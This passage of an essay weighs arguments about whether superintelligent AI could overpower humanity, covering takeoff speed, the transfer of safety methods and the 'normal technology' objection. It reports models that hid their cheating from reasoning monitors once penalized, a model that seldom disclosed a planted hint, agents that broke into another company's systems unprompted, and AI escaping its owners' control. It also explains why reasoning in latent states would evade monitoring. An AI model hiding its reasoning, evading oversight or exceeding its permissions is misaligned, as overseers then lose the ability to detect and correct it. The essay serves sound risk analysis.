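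Greenblatt puts a skilled human 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman system at 7.5, a gap of 5.5. He guesses that once AI matches top humans, each tenfold increase in compute will add about 1.2 standard deviations. If that rate held for the whole gap, closing it would take about 38,000 times as much compute (10^(5.5/1.2)).

How much this would slow a takeoff depends on the starting point. If ten H100s are enough for a skilled human level, 380,000 are enough for a strongly superhuman one, and the Colossus 2 site has enough power for more than that. If the first working version is instead 1,000 times less efficient, which is closer to what Greenblatt expects, the strongly superhuman level would take 380 million H100s, near the top of Epoch AI's range for 2030. Progress would then have to wait for better algorithms or many more chips. Byrnes's sudden takeoff therefore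 depends mostly on his claim about efficiency, which he bases on his views about what the brain computes and doesn't defend in the essay.

Byrnes also predicts that language models will only ever be research tools, much like a search engine. AI solved open mathematical problems in 2026, which weakens that prediction but doesn't show that language models can become superintelligent in general. A system that can find missing steps in mathematics may be able to find a missing learning algorithm, in which case the estimate of 5 to 25 years could be too long.

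### Would a new method undo today's safety work?

Byrnes also thinks a new method would be harder to make safe. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that today's models usually behave decently because they learned their behaviour from people, who usually do too. He illustrates the role of imitation with a partly invented example, in which a random network has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a certain proof. Pretraining, which teaches the model to imitate people, raises this to 0.1 percent, and all later training raises it to 30 percent. On those figures, imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total increase.

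Brain-like AI would lack this foundation. It would learn everything through reinforcement learning from a reward that programmers wrote as code, and it would pursue what the code rewards, even if the programmers meant something else. Byrnes expects it to treat people as useful or inconvenient objects unless the programmers find a way to make kindness rewarding in itself. It would also keep learning while it worked, so developers might learn little from a safety test in January about how the system would behave in June.

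Greenblatt agrees that the two kinds of AI could differ a great deal, but he thinks much of today's safety work would transfer, including training on human feedback, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and control (preventing an AI from doing damage even if it tries to). He seems right about control, since restricting an AI's access to weapons laboratories or having other systems monitor it makes sense however it learned. Whether human feedback would transfer is more doubtful, because at present it adjusts a model that already behaves much like a person.

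Monitoring a model's written reasoning is the clearest example of a safety method that could disappear. Reasoning models write their intermediate steps in ordinary language, so people or other models can check them for signs of cheating. In 2025 OpenAI researchers caught a model cheating on programming tasks this way. When they penalized the model for suspicious reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Anthropic found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a planted hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The method is already imperfect, but losing it would still be a serious setback.

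Developers have a reason to give up reasoning in readable text. Choosing one token from 100,000 conveys about 17 bits of information, while the network's internal state might contain 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in all. A model that passed this state directly to its next step could carry far more information forward, but it would leave no text for anyone to read. Meta researchers tried a small version of this in 2024, and in the "AI 2027" scenario a fictional company adopts it in March 2027.

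That would be a modest change to a language model rather than a new paradigm. Byrnes similarly warns that the decency that models learned from human text will matter less as companies do more reinforcement learning. Safety work that relies on present models could become obsolete even if scaling continues, though a change of method would probably make more of it obsolete at once. For instance, Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss would not apply to a system that doesn't predict text.

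### What danger is left if AI stops at the human level?

If instead no new method arrives and AI stays about as capable as a good professional, Karnofsky's argument from numbers would still apply, because companies could run many copies. The number of copies could keep rising after ability stopped improving. If running costs fell tenfold a year, a company that could afford 100,000 copies could afford 100 million three years later. Costs might fall much more slowly if algorithms had stopped improving too. If they halved every two and a half years, which is Cotra's rate for hardware, the same increase would take about 25 years.

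Current AI can also already act against its developers' wishes. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. A plateau in capabilities wouldn't by itself remove that kind of behaviour.

But incidents like this are better evidence for the aims premise than for the capability premise. A system that can break into a company is far less capable than one that could overpower every government. A plateau would also greatly help the people trying to stop a takeover. They could study the same generation of models for years, repair the weaknesses they found and use equally capable AI for defence. An AI planning a takeover couldn't count on a smarter successor to finish it. Those advantages would be much smaller if the AIs sided with one another, but people would have years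 to investigate whether they did.

A slow catastrophe seems more plausible in this scenario than a sudden one. Christiano's automated companies gradually outcompete human organizations and then escape their owners' control. They could do this without being smarter than the best human executives, as long as they were competent, cheap and widespread. People could still stop the process long after it started, so the outcome would depend less on AI's abilities than on whether governments and owners were willing to give up the profits.

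### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the capability premise is about the right thing. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they reject the picture of intelligence as a single scale on which AI rises past humans. They focus more on power, and point out that people have always gained it by using technology, which now includes AI.

They also distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning methods into products and the even slower work of changing how organizations operate. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Regulation and caution slow adoption further in fields where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, scaling could continue for years without producing a sudden catastrophe, because nobody would hand control to AI that quickly.

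This objection could succeed even if all four claims about superintelligence were true, because it concerns the step from ability to power. Byrnes answers it most directly. He notes that the eight billion people alive have much the same brain design, and that a person who wants to take up industrial design can learn it without a research project to adapt the human brain to the job. AI that learned as well as people do would not need lengthy adaptation either.

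In OpenAI's records, today's agents succeed far more often at some kinds of research work than at others, so Narayanan and Kapoor describe the present better than Byrnes does. Their argument is weakest where AI can have effects without customers adopting it. AI companies do AI research themselves and can use a new model for it on the day it finishes training. An AI that steals passwords doesn't need businesses to reorganize around it either.

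They made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg's finding that AI beat professional canvassers at raising money is some evidence against this, though donors may not see giving to charity as against their interests.

### Is a case that survives every outcome unfalsifiable?

Some people argue that AI will soon be dangerous if scaling works, that a new method will be more dangerous if scaling fails, and that copies of human-level AI may be dangerous enough if no new method replaces it. Critics reasonably ask what could ever count against this view. Matthew Barnett and two colleagues at the start-up Mechanize make this objection in the title of their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a related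 complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers thought experiments instead of the extraordinary evidence its extraordinary claim requires.

"Superintelligence is possible" is almost impossible to refute, because a failure to build something never proves that nobody could. The other three claims, "near", "fast" and "familiar", are much easier to refute. "Near" is wrong if superintelligence hasn't been built by 2045. If AI takes ten years to move from average to expert human ability, that would count against "fast". "Familiar" is false if a different kind of system reaches superintelligence first.

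The estimate of overall risk should also change with the evidence, even if it never reaches zero. This example uses invented figures. Someone divides their belief among the four scenarios, then revises it after several years in which models barely improve.

| Scenario | Belief today | Belief after a long stall | Chance of AI able to overpower humanity by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling keeps working | 35% | 5% | 80% |
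| AI automates AI research | 30% | 15% | 70% |
| Progress stops at about human level | 15% | 50% | 10% |
| A new method replaces language models | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| **Overall chance** | **58.5%** | **31.5%** | |

The stall cuts the chance nearly in half, although dangerous AI remains possible in every row. Evidence often lowers the probability of an outcome without ruling it out. For example, a patient might die from any of several diseases, but a test that makes the deadliest one less likely still improves the prognosis.

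This reply works only for people who revise their estimates, and some versions of the case for catastrophe make that difficult. Byrnes expects the dangerous method to look irrelevant until perhaps two years before superintelligence, so the absence of warning signs can't reassure him much. But his claim that language models will never reach superintelligence could be proved wrong, and he says we will probably find out quite soon.

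The charge is fairest against people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. In 2021 Yudkowsky was deeply pessimistic, though he suspected that GPT models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He has remained so even though they improved enormously. This is consistent, because his pessimism comes mainly from the aims premise and the correction premise. But Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. To be that confident, he has to expect disaster in nearly every scenario, so learning which scenario we are in could not change his mind by much.
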